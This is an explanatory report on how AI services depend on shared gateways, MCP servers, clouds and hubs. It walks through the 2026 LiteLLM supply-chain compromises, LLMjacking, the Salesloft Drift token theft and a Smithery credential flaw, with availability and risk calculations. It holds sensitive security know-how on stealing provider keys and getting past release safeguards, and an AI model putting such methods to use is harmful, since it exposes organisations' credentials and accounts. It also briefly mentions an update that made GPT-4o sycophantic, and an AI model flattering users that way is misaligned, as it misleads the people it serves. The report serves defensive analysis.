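# Concentration points in AI infrastructure as single points of catastrophic failure

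## How AI services are built and where they depend on one component

An AI service, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that reads email and issues refunds, passes a request to a trained model and uses the result. Most companies that offer one rent the model from one supplier, computers from another and connecting software from several more, and many of those suppliers rent from each other. This specialisation makes AI cheaper to build, but when a widely used supplier fails, its customers' services can all fail too.

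AI business is concentrated in a small share of companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted business ties from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 80% of the ties, and concentration has trended upward even as more companies joined the network. The search started from 36 large model providers and counted reported relationships, not money or traffic, so part of the pattern reflects which companies journalists write about. But market shares are also concentrated. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that agents run on. Three model developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and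 Google, account for over 80% of deployments.

### The path of one request

Take an imaginary travel company whose agent handles refund emails. A customer writes to ask for the price of a cancelled flight.

The email first reaches the orchestration layer, the software that schedules AI jobs and links models, tools and data into a workflow. It opens a job and assembles the text the model will need: the email, the company's refund rules and a list of available tools. Some orchestration products also assign work to clusters of GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run.

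The assembled text then goes to an AI gateway, which stores an organisation's keys for several model providers. The gateway checks that the request comes from a permitted application, chooses a provider, attaches that provider's key and sends the request on. The documentation for Workato's *Model Gateway* lists connections to Anthropic, OpenAI, Azure OpenAI, AWS Bedrock, Fireworks and Gemini, together with the credentials for each. Redpanda's comparable product routes every model call through the gateway and keeps the API keys in a secret store. This is good practice in one respect, because individual applications no longer carry provider keys that their programmers might leak, but it also puts all the keys in one place.

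The inference provider comes next. It runs the model on its own or rented computers, and may be a frontier lab serving its own models, a specialist firm or a cloud company. For the refund email, the model first outputs an instruction to look up the booking. The model cannot access the booking system directly, so the agent software does the lookup through an MCP server.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. Its specification, *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), divides the work among a host (the AI application), a client inside the host, and a server that offers particular tools. Each client connects to exactly one server, and the full conversation stays with the host. The server can run on the user's machine or somewhere on the internet. In this case it runs at the booking company,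 where it fetches the record and returns it. The result then goes through the gateway to the model, which drafts a reply, so one refund email passes through the gateway and the provider at least twice.

MCP has spread quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet and tested 119 of them closely. Of those 119, 81 connected to an outside service on the user's behalf. About 40% of the 7,973 servers required no login. Most of the open servers in the study's sample were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

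All of this runs on a cloud, which supplies the computers, storage and networks. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Gateway* documentation describes a design with one centrally managed deployment of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that attackers compromised twice in 2026. Several copies of the program can run side by side, so losing one matters little. But they all use the same database, and the database, the network entry point and the store of secrets are all Amazon Web Services (AWS) products.

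Engineers download open models, datasets and code from the model hub before any request arrives, so the hub is not on the request path itself. Hugging Face (2026), the best-known hub, reported that it reached 13 million users in 2025 and by then hosted more than two million public models and half a million public datasets. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that 42.8% of the models it examined relied on other models. The travel company's agent will probably keep working if the hub goes offline for an afternoon, but if the hub distributes a corrupted file, the company may install it the following week.

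### What each layer gathers

Three assets matter in the cases that follow: credentials, access to computing, and model weights. The table shows where each is typically concentrated, though individual products differ.

| Layer | Credentials | Computing access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration layer | Yes: keys for the models, tools and databases in each workflow | Often: it sends jobs to GPU clusters | Sometimes: models in training or loaded for a job |
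| AI gateway | Yes: keys for every connected provider | Indirectly: the keys buy model time on the owner's account | No |
| MCP server | Yes: often tokens for users' accounts elsewhere | Rarely | No |
| Inference provider, including a frontier lab serving its own models | Yes: customers' access keys | Yes: its GPU fleet | Yes: every model it runs |
| Cloud | Yes: customers' accounts and secret stores | Yes | Yes: models that developers and customers keep there |
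| Model hub | Yes: users' access tokens | Some: it also runs jobs for users | Yes: public models and private ones |

AI services are most concentrated at cloud providers. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is an AWS service that sells access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS deploys each developer's models in a separate AWS account that the developer cannot access. AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* adds that when a customer tunes a model on its own data, AWS makes a private copy for that customer. One company therefore holds the weights of competing developers and of many of their customers. The separate accounts protect against one break-in exposing all of these weights, unless the flaw is in something the accounts share.

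The smaller layers deserve as much attention because they tend to have weaker defences. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of the software around deployed models as young, quick to change and often outside hardened production environments. An inference server without a login can let strangers use expensive GPUs for free and copy the models on it, and a misplaced configuration file can reveal an organisation's provider keys. Some gateways also cover more than one layer. WSO2's gateway handles traffic to both model providers and MCP servers, so a single fault could cut an agent off from its model and its tools at the same time.

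### Four terms for how failures spread

- A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure stops or compromises everything that depends on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers an example from aviation: flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on the reading of one sensor.
- *Blast radius* is the set of systems and organisations that one failure can harm. For an agent that writes and deploys code, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures it by how many services the agent's permissions can reach.
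- A *common-mode failure* occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. Two insurers' agents might make the same mistake on the same morning because the developer of the model under both has just updated it.
- A *cascade* is a failure in one system that causes failures in others in turn. A thief who takes a key from one company's gateway might find, in the account that it opens, the keys to a second company's systems.

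The four terms overlap, and one incident can be an example of all of them, but the problems they describe need different remedies. A spare supplier protects against a single point of failure, but not against a flaw that both suppliers have. Trout and colleagues similarly distinguish dependence on one firm from weaknesses common to the technology, such as a fault in MCP itself. As of July 2026, they knew only of proof-of-concept attacks on such shared weaknesses, none of which had caused a major loss, and they partly credited rapid patching. Cascades require limits on what each credential can access. Formal models of shared dependence quantify these differences.

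### Loss of service

The first harm users notice is that the model stops answering. Engineers measure this loss of service by availability, the percentage of time a system works. AWS's *Availability* guide distinguishes a soft dependency, whose failure the application can work around, from a hard dependency, whose failure takes the application down too. If hard dependencies fail independently of one another, their availabilities multiply.

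Here is an illustrative calculation with invented but plausible figures. Suppose that the travel company's gateway is available 99.9% of the time, its inference provider 99.5% and its cloud 99.9%, and that the agent needs all three:

$$0.999 \times 0.995 \times 0.999 \approx 0.993$$

The agent works about 99.3% of the time, so it is down for about 61 hours a year. The provider alone accounts for about 44 of those hours.

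Now add a second provider, also at 99.5%, which fails independently of the first and takes over at once. The agent loses its model only when both are down, which happens $0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025$ of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The whole chain becomes:

$$0.999 \times (1 - 0.005^2) \times 0.999 \approx 0.998$$

Downtime falls to about 18 hours. Nearly all of that comes from the gateway and the cloud, which both providers' traffic still has to cross. A third provider could save at most 13 more minutes, so the company would do better to spend its money on a second gateway or cloud.

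Real backups work partly like this one. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a spare provider ready, and the documentation for LiteLLM describes automatic retries on an alternative when a request fails. But the gateway itself makes the switch, so the backup is no help when the gateway is down. It is also optimistic to assume that the two providers fail independently. If a tenth of each provider's downtime hit both at once, perhaps because they rented from the same data centre, the chain would be down for about 22 hours a year instead of 18. The overlap would add more than four hours to the 13 minutes of shared downtime expected if their failures were independent.

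Availability metrics also don't detect when an AI service keeps answering but answers badly. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a credit model that scores every application on time while its decisions become less accurate. A supplier can cause the same problem with a single update, without any downtime. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic.

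An outage is still the easiest of these harms to repair. Once engineers restart the system or route around the fault, the service works as before. Work left undone in the meantime may cause harm, which could be severe for a hospital or a payments company, but the damage stops growing when the service returns.

### Loss of secrets and loss of weights

A stolen credential is harder to deal with, but its owner can rotate it, which means cancelling the old key and issuing a new one so that servers no longer accept the stolen copy. To do this in time, a company has to learn of the theft, work out which keys the thief could have reached, and replace each one without breaking the software that uses it. When the thief has robbed a shared supplier, hundreds of its customers may have to do the same work, and each stays exposed until it finishes. Rotation also cannot undo the copying of customer records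 before the key stopped working.

Replacing a stolen access key makes the old one useless, but a developer has no similar way to disable stolen model weights. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without a server checking for permission. Police might recover a disk, but nobody could show that it was the only copy.

A stolen copy of a model also lacks the safeguards that the company operates around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can monitor and ban customers of its own service, but not someone who runs a stolen copy.

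A stolen model can't be recovered, but two things reduce the copy's value. Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, which keeps some thieves from making much use of it, and the model falls behind as newer ones appear. Theft isn't a concern for open models, because their developers have already published the weights. The danger with those is that a hub might distribute an altered version.

### What "catastrophic" means here

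Here, harm is catastrophic if it is very large, spreads across many organisations, and is hard or impossible to reverse. There is no agreed monetary threshold for "very large". As an example of scale, Trout and colleagues consider a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. They think it could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover.

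This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve that term for extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment, and insist that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these. Similar care is useful when applying the lower bar, because an incident can easily meet only part of its definition. A day-long cloud outage may hit thousands of companies but leave little lasting damage. The theft of one lab's model weights is immediately irreversible, but whether it harms anyone beyond that lab depends on who has the copy and what the model can do.

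## An AI gateway compromised twice: LiteLLM in 2026

Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. In March they uploaded the malicious versions with a stolen publishing credential. LiteLLM's developers rebuilt its release system to prevent a repeat, but in October attackers took control of the new system and used it to publish another malicious version.

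### What LiteLLM does and who installs it

Model providers expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM lets programmers write every request in OpenAI's format and translates it for more than 100 models. Programmers can add LiteLLM to their programs as a library, a package of ready-made code. An organisation can also run it as a server that handles model traffic for all its applications, as in the Ministry of Justice's design.

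Like other gateways, a LiteLLM server holds a key for every connected provider, because each provider answers only requests that include a key it issued. The applications behind the gateway use separate keys that work only on the gateway. An organisation can encrypt the stored provider keys, but the gateway must decrypt them before use. Whoever controls a running gateway can therefore run up charges on every provider account connected to it.

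Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month in March 2026. The number of users is far smaller, because automated systems often download a fresh copy each time they test or build a program. Many people also install LiteLLM without choosing to, because it can come with other AI development tools that rely on it. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among those tools.

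### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for known security flaws. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also replaced the files behind 75 of the 76 version labels of a Trivy add-on for GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code. So a project that had stayed on an older version of the add-on could still receive malicious files.

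LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes new versions. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, gives three reasons why a compromised scanner could do so much damage. The pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it used. All of its steps ran in a shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which worked until someone cancelled them.

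On 24 March the attackers used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python programmers download code. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so customers could not have detected the attack by reading it. LiteLLM relied on Trivy, PyPI accepted LiteLLM's credential, and users' computers installed the versions PyPI supplied.

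The malicious versions collected whatever secrets they could find on a computer and sent them to the attackers. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) lists cloud keys, database passwords and keys to remote servers among the targets. A library like LiteLLM often runs on programmers' machines and in build pipelines, where such secrets are common, so the attackers could get much more than AI keys.

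A bug in the malware helped expose the attack by overloading and crashing some of the machines it infected. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that the theft might otherwise have continued unnoticed. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch.

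The LiteLLM compromise was part of a wider campaign. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, to the same Trivy compromise. It also explains that such attacks spread when attackers use keys stolen from a developer's machine to tamper with that developer's packages, which then steal more keys from the people who install them. Trend Micro found that the campaign targeted programmers' tools in general rather than AI infrastructure specifically, but an AI gateway turned out to be a valuable target.

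### How far the March compromise spread

Reports differ on how long the malicious versions were online and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM said they were online for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ reported over 40,000 downloads. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the site and keeps the records. Its download count also can't be combined with LiteLLM's shorter time, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 a minute across all versions.

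At that normal rate, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 installations during those two and a half hours. Nearly half therefore took the newest version automatically. The rest mostly avoided the malware because someone had specified a particular older version.

Many LiteLLM gateways escaped the March compromise, so organisations that ran one did not necessarily lose their provider keys. Dholakia and Jaffer reported that the malware did not reach LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the server that was pinned to specific versions of the code it needed. The danger was mainly to people who had installed the Python package, including some who had built their own gateway from it.

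In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that about 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines were affected. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, wrote more cautiously that the releases "may have" exposed credentials from these organisations. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count, so it must include pipelines that did not download their own copy from PyPI. Companies often share one local copy of a package among many pipelines, which may explain the difference. The figure may also include pipelines whose secrets an infected machine could reach.

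Exposure means that a thief had an opportunity. To show an intrusion, an investigator would need evidence that the malware ran, that it sent out a working credential, and that someone later used that credential to enter a system. A count of exposed organisations gives equal weight to a company that might have lost nothing of value, because it installed the bad version on an isolated test machine, and one that might have lost the key to its main database through a single infected laptop.

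Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, found that some of the exposed keys still worked five months after the attack. Their owners had probably not rotated them, perhaps because nobody had told them about the theft or because replacing a key can break the software that depends on it. PyPI's quick removal of the malware therefore did not end the danger, since a thief could still have used these keys that summer. Beaumont's finding doesn't show whether anyone had used them.

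About a week after the malicious releases, Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM compromise and said it was one of thousands of affected companies. Mercor recruits specialists to produce and check training data, and several frontier labs buy from it. An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen Mercor's data. Integrity360 cites reports that TeamPCP works with Lapsus$, which makes the connection plausible, but an extortion group has reason to exaggerate what it holds.

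Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but looked into whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was not affected. Mercor was itself a concentration point, because rival labs had trusted the same supplier with information about how they train their models. A lab cannot take back such information once a competitor has it. The likely damage is to the labs' commercial secrets, though, and training data is far less useful to a thief than a finished model.

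Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Convicting them might stop those two, but it would not cancel the stolen keys or show who else has copies.

### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes the malware

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. It contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and submitted it for review. According to LiteLLM's own analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the team noticed the mistake quickly, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

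The platform's agents needed access to GitHub to submit code, so LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token from the account that owned the company's entire GitHub organisation. On 10 October, four and a half months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which allowed them to change anything LiteLLM kept on GitHub. According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker also stole tokens from two engineers that day.

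Eleven days later the attacker used these accounts to publish a malicious release. LiteLLM's restrictions on its release system blocked an attempt to get a change approved in the normal way, but the attacker could turn them off with the owner's token. At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 from a malicious copy of the code. The malware was also in official Docker images, unlike in March, but it was not in LiteLLM's private version for enterprise customers.

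An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, less than half an hour after publication and just after five in the morning in California. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because Jensen, Wang and their colleagues had to wake the people who could remove them.

The package was online for a little under two hours. Martin reported that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package on an internet-connected computer to assume that the attackers had their credentials, and to change every password and key that computer could reach. Microsoft found that the malware became active whenever an infected computer ran any Python program, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in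 resulting from the release.

### Why the fixes made after March were not enough

After March, LiteLLM addressed all three causes it had identified. It separated the testing, scanning and publishing steps so that a compromised scanner could no longer read publishing secrets. It replaced its permanent PyPI credential with ones that expire quickly, and specified the exact versions of outside tools its pipeline should use. It also added signatures and build records so that customers could check that a release had come from its pipeline.

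Depending on fewer outside packages also gave LiteLLM some protection. On 11 May, researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using Mistral's package.

These were sensible fixes for the March problem. If attackers had again used a stolen credential to upload a package to PyPI, it would have lacked LiteLLM's signature, and customers who checked signatures could have rejected it. But in October the malicious release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline and carried a valid signature. A signature shows who published a file, so customers can rely on it only while the publisher controls its own systems.

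LiteLLM had also weakened one of its protections. Normally an engineer started a release, and it had to be approved from a special account that worked only on a device in the company's office. That week, to publish fixes faster, the company had let one engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule anyway. The rule alone would not have stopped the attack, but it would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, which someone might have noticed.

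LiteLLM repeated a mistake it had already identified in March by keeping a long-lived credential where one break-in could expose it. The company removed such credentials from its release pipeline but left a more powerful one in an experimental tool, where it had less reason to expect an attack. A defender has to protect every system that holds a powerful key, including those that nobody considers important. Cancelling the leaked key in May would also have stopped the attack, with very little effort.

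LiteLLM responded more drastically to the October attack. It removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation, set out to cancel all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, and replaced the key it used to sign Docker images. In November it stopped using a stored signing key, which left no key to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could still get a valid signature from it. Cancelling old tokens and tightening control of the owner account matter more for preventing a similar attack.

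### Stolen accounts and exposed gateways

The attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud about four and a half hours after the October upload, and less than three hours after PyPI froze the release. The attacker wanted to know which AI models each account could use. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill.

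Jensen and Wang found that the attacker also searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to inference providers. Such keys are easy to profit from because a thief can use the models immediately, without finding a buyer for stolen files. A spending limit on the victim's account with the provider caps the loss, but the victim's own service may stop when the thief reaches the limit.

LLMjacking could create safety risks as well as financial losses. A provider that bans dangerous users sees the victim's name on the account, so it may take longer to identify the person using it. The provider's filters still apply, though, and it can close the account once it detects the abuse.

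Criminals can also get keys from gateways that their owners left open. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. A stranger could have used the models behind those gateways without any malware. Microsoft reported in August 2026, and Amazon in November, that attackers were looking for exposed gateways.

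Even a gateway with a proper login can have a flaw. In the spring, LiteLLM fixed and announced one that put the keys stored in a gateway at risk. Attackers were exploiting it within 36 hours of the announcement, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. A researcher quoted in the article said the attackers understood how LiteLLM was built and went directly for the provider keys. They chose gateways deliberately, whereas TeamPCP had found one more or less by accident a few weeks earlier, in March.

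Attacks this fast make it hard to decide when to install updates. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have protected users from both LiteLLM compromises, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. But a company that waited three days to install a security fix in the spring would have left its gateway open to attack for half of that time or more. PyPI therefore suggests combining the cooldown with tools that recognise security fixes and install them at once. Cooldowns also work only if somebody examines new versions early. The October report from an outside researcher shows that this can happen quickly.

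Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) announced in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that LiteLLM would try to ease the problem by distributing fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them. They argue that attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. Organisations with early access will be safer, but everyone else will unknowingly run the flawed version for longer. The arrangement also fails if an attacker gets into the private registry and reads the fixes before LiteLLM publishes them.

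### Failures without an attacker

Gateways also fail by accident. LiteLLM has published detailed reports of its own failures, several of which began in the features that make a gateway attractive.

Automatic retries are one example. LiteLLM keeps a record of each failed attempt, and after a small code change in August, this record roughly doubled with every retry. In September, one enterprise customer's provider kept failing while a database the gateway used was unreachable, and the growing records filled the servers' memory, with one process reaching 61 gigabytes. Thousands of requests returned errors, and clients gave up on tens of thousands more. LiteLLM had written a fix four days before the trouble began but had left it out of the version the customer was running.

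In April, brief database problems took down several customers' gateways. LiteLLM's designers had meant the gateway to keep working without the database for a while and reconnect once it recovered. Instead, the gateway froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, and the software supervising the servers treated them as dead and restarted them.

Another failure only increased customers' bills. Providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, such as the long instructions at the start of a conversation. Between 4 and 10 July, two versions of LiteLLM rearranged some requests to Amazon Bedrock, which lost customers most of this discount. Those who reported the problem saw their teams' daily spending double or triple for the same work. Every request succeeded, so an ordinary availability monitor would have shown a healthy service.

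LiteLLM also discovered in March, six days before the first malicious release, that some customers' gateways had been writing API keys into their logs in readable form. Administrators and anyone with access to the customer's monitoring system could see the keys. The company could not say how long this had gone on.

None of these faults spread beyond LiteLLM's customers, and the company repaired most of them within days. But they suggest that the availability calculation in the previous section should not have treated gateway and provider failures as independent. In September the provider's failure helped cause the gateway's, so the backup was likely to fail when the customer needed it.

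### Whether a gateway is worth the risk

A gateway gives an organisation one place to control its use of AI. LiteLLM describes a finance agent that several departments share. The gateway identifies who made each request, applies their department's permissions and charges that department's budget. Without a gateway, every application would need its own version of these controls. A gateway also makes it easier to switch providers, which reduces dependence on any single model developer.

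A gateway improves security partly by reducing the number of provider keys a company has to protect. Suppose a company has 40 applications that each use the same three providers. If every application has its own keys, the company has 120 provider keys in 40 places. With a gateway, it needs only three provider keys, plus 40 gateway keys with a small budget each. If one application leaks its gateway key, an administrator can cancel that key immediately, and until then the thief can spend only that application's budget.

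Now suppose that each application has a 2% chance per year of leaking its provider keys, and that a gateway would have a 1% chance. These figures are invented. Without the gateway, the company should expect 0.8 applications a year to leak their provider keys:

$$40 \times 0.02 = 0.8$$

With the gateway, a leak exposes the access of all 40 applications at once, so the expected number is:

$$40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$$

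The gateway halves the average number of applications exposed, but it creates a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that all 40 are exposed together. If the applications leaked independently, that chance would be practically zero. A company that could survive a few small thefts but not one large one might reasonably decide against the gateway.

The calculation also covers only one company. If 1,000 companies ran gateways that failed independently, about ten would suffer a theft in an average year, and each could get help from specialists who weren't busy with the others. But companies that run the same gateway software can all install the same malicious update on the same morning. Each company's risk might still be 1%, but the number of victims in a bad year would be far higher. A buyer has little reason to consider this, since choosing a less popular gateway would barely change the number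 of victims and might mean worse software.

Organisations can keep many of a gateway's benefits at lower risk. They can run separate gateways for unrelated departments, so that one theft exposes fewer keys, and keep them all off the public internet. They can also set a spending limit with each provider, because a thief who controls the gateway can ignore the budgets set inside it. For a company with 40 applications, a gateway with these precautions is probably safer than 120 scattered keys. A company with two applications and one provider benefits much less and could reasonably do without one.

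## Services that connect AI to other software: Drift and Smithery

While AI gateways hold keys to models, services that connect AI to business software hold keys to their customers' email, files and sales records. In August 2025, thieves used keys stolen from Drift, a chat agent owned by the American software company Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of organisations. Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, had a flaw that could have allowed a theft on a similar scale. Researchers found the flaw two months before the Drift theft, and Smithery fixed it within days. The researchers found no sign that criminals had used it.

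### How a connected service gets lasting access

Suppose the travel company wants the chat agent on its website to record promising customers in Salesforce, a widely used system for sales and support records. An administrator clicks "connect", logs in to Salesforce and approves a list of permissions. Salesforce then issues the agent's supplier a token, a string of characters that lets the supplier's software act within those permissions. The supplier never sees the administrator's password. This way of delegating access follows a standard called OAuth.

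The supplier usually gets two tokens. The access token expires soon, often within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer and lets the software obtain new access tokens without another login, so the agent can keep working for months. A thief who copies the refresh token may get the same lasting access. Two-step login does not stop the thief, because the administrator has already approved the connection.

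Some services don't support OAuth, so the customer gives the supplier an ordinary API key instead. These keys often have no expiry date and allow more access than the supplier needs.

The supplier has to store all these credentials because its software uses them when the customer is not there. If 1,000 customers each connect three services, the supplier holds 3,000 credentials, though each customer sees only its own three. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app. But an attacker who got into Salesloft's AWS account could also get into those customers' Salesforce data.

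### The theft from Drift

Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors and pass likely buyers to sales staff. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and explored the systems behind Drift. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS account and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate the theft.

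According to SpecterOps, the intruder got from GitHub to AWS through secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub, so the security of AWS depended on the security of GitHub. The AI in the chat agent played no part. Salesloft had not said how the intruder got into GitHub when CyberScoop published *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* in September.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The data included support cases and details of users and sales. The thieves then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and his colleagues at Google concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. They did not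 need a flaw in Salesforce because their tokens were valid.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft also wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. The thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, eight days after Salesloft's assurance, Google's researchers advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the stolen tokens included some for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

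Google estimated that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. In The Record's *Salesloft*, Larsen said Google knew of at least 700 victims. But The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. That count depended on companies admitting the theft, while Google could draw on its investigation. The figure of 700 is therefore the better guide to how many organisations the thieves reached, though it does not measure how much each one lost.

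A Telegram group claimed responsibility without offering proof. Larsen told Krebs on Security that he saw no compelling evidence linking the theft to any known group.

The response also interrupted customers' work. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections still missing. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product until 7 September, although Mandiant found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there.

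The OAuth tokens were the easiest credentials to steal in bulk, but because they were stored centrally, Salesloft could cancel them all itself by changing the keys it managed. Customers who had given Drift an API key had to cancel it themselves with each outside service.

### Why security companies were among the victims

The Record's list of victims includes Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable and Proofpoint, which all sell security products or services. The thieves didn't have to break through these companies' own defences, because Salesforce accepted the tokens that the companies had authorised for Drift.

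Security companies' support records are also valuable to thieves because a customer asking for help may paste in a log or configuration file that contains a working key. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson confirming that the stolen data included victims' secrets.

Cloudflare (2025) describes its own losses in detail. It used Salesforce to manage support cases and Drift to let website visitors contact it. The thieves first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, and on 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled Drift's connection to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

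Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens, which let their holders manage services at Cloudflare. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft. It found no suspicious activity involving those tokens and no intrusion into its services or infrastructure.

The breach spread from Drift to Cloudflare's support records and could have spread from there to Cloudflare's customers. A customer that had never used Drift could have lost control of its account because it had once asked Cloudflare for help. In Cloudflare's case, the damage appears to have stopped at the stolen records.

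Limiting Drift's access helped. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift Security Incident* (2025) explains that Sophos, another security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, a Sophos subsidiary, had shut down its Drift account and connections in April. Ending a subscription may not be enough, though. CyberScoop reported that Mandiant had identified one victim that might have been a former Drift customer. If so, its token probably still worked after its contract ended.

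### One credential for 3,000 servers

Smithery runs a registry of MCP servers, where users can find tools for their AI applications. It also hosts many of the servers, building the code that developers submit and running it on machines rented from the cloud company Fly.io. This saves developers work, but it makes Smithery responsible for servers that handle other people's credentials.

In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, a company that makes tools for finding leaked secrets, found that Smithery's build system did not properly separate submitted projects from its own files. One of the build system's files contained a Fly.io credential. The system needed this credential to store packaged software, but the credential also gave control over the machines running 3,243 applications. Most of these applications were MCP servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own service.

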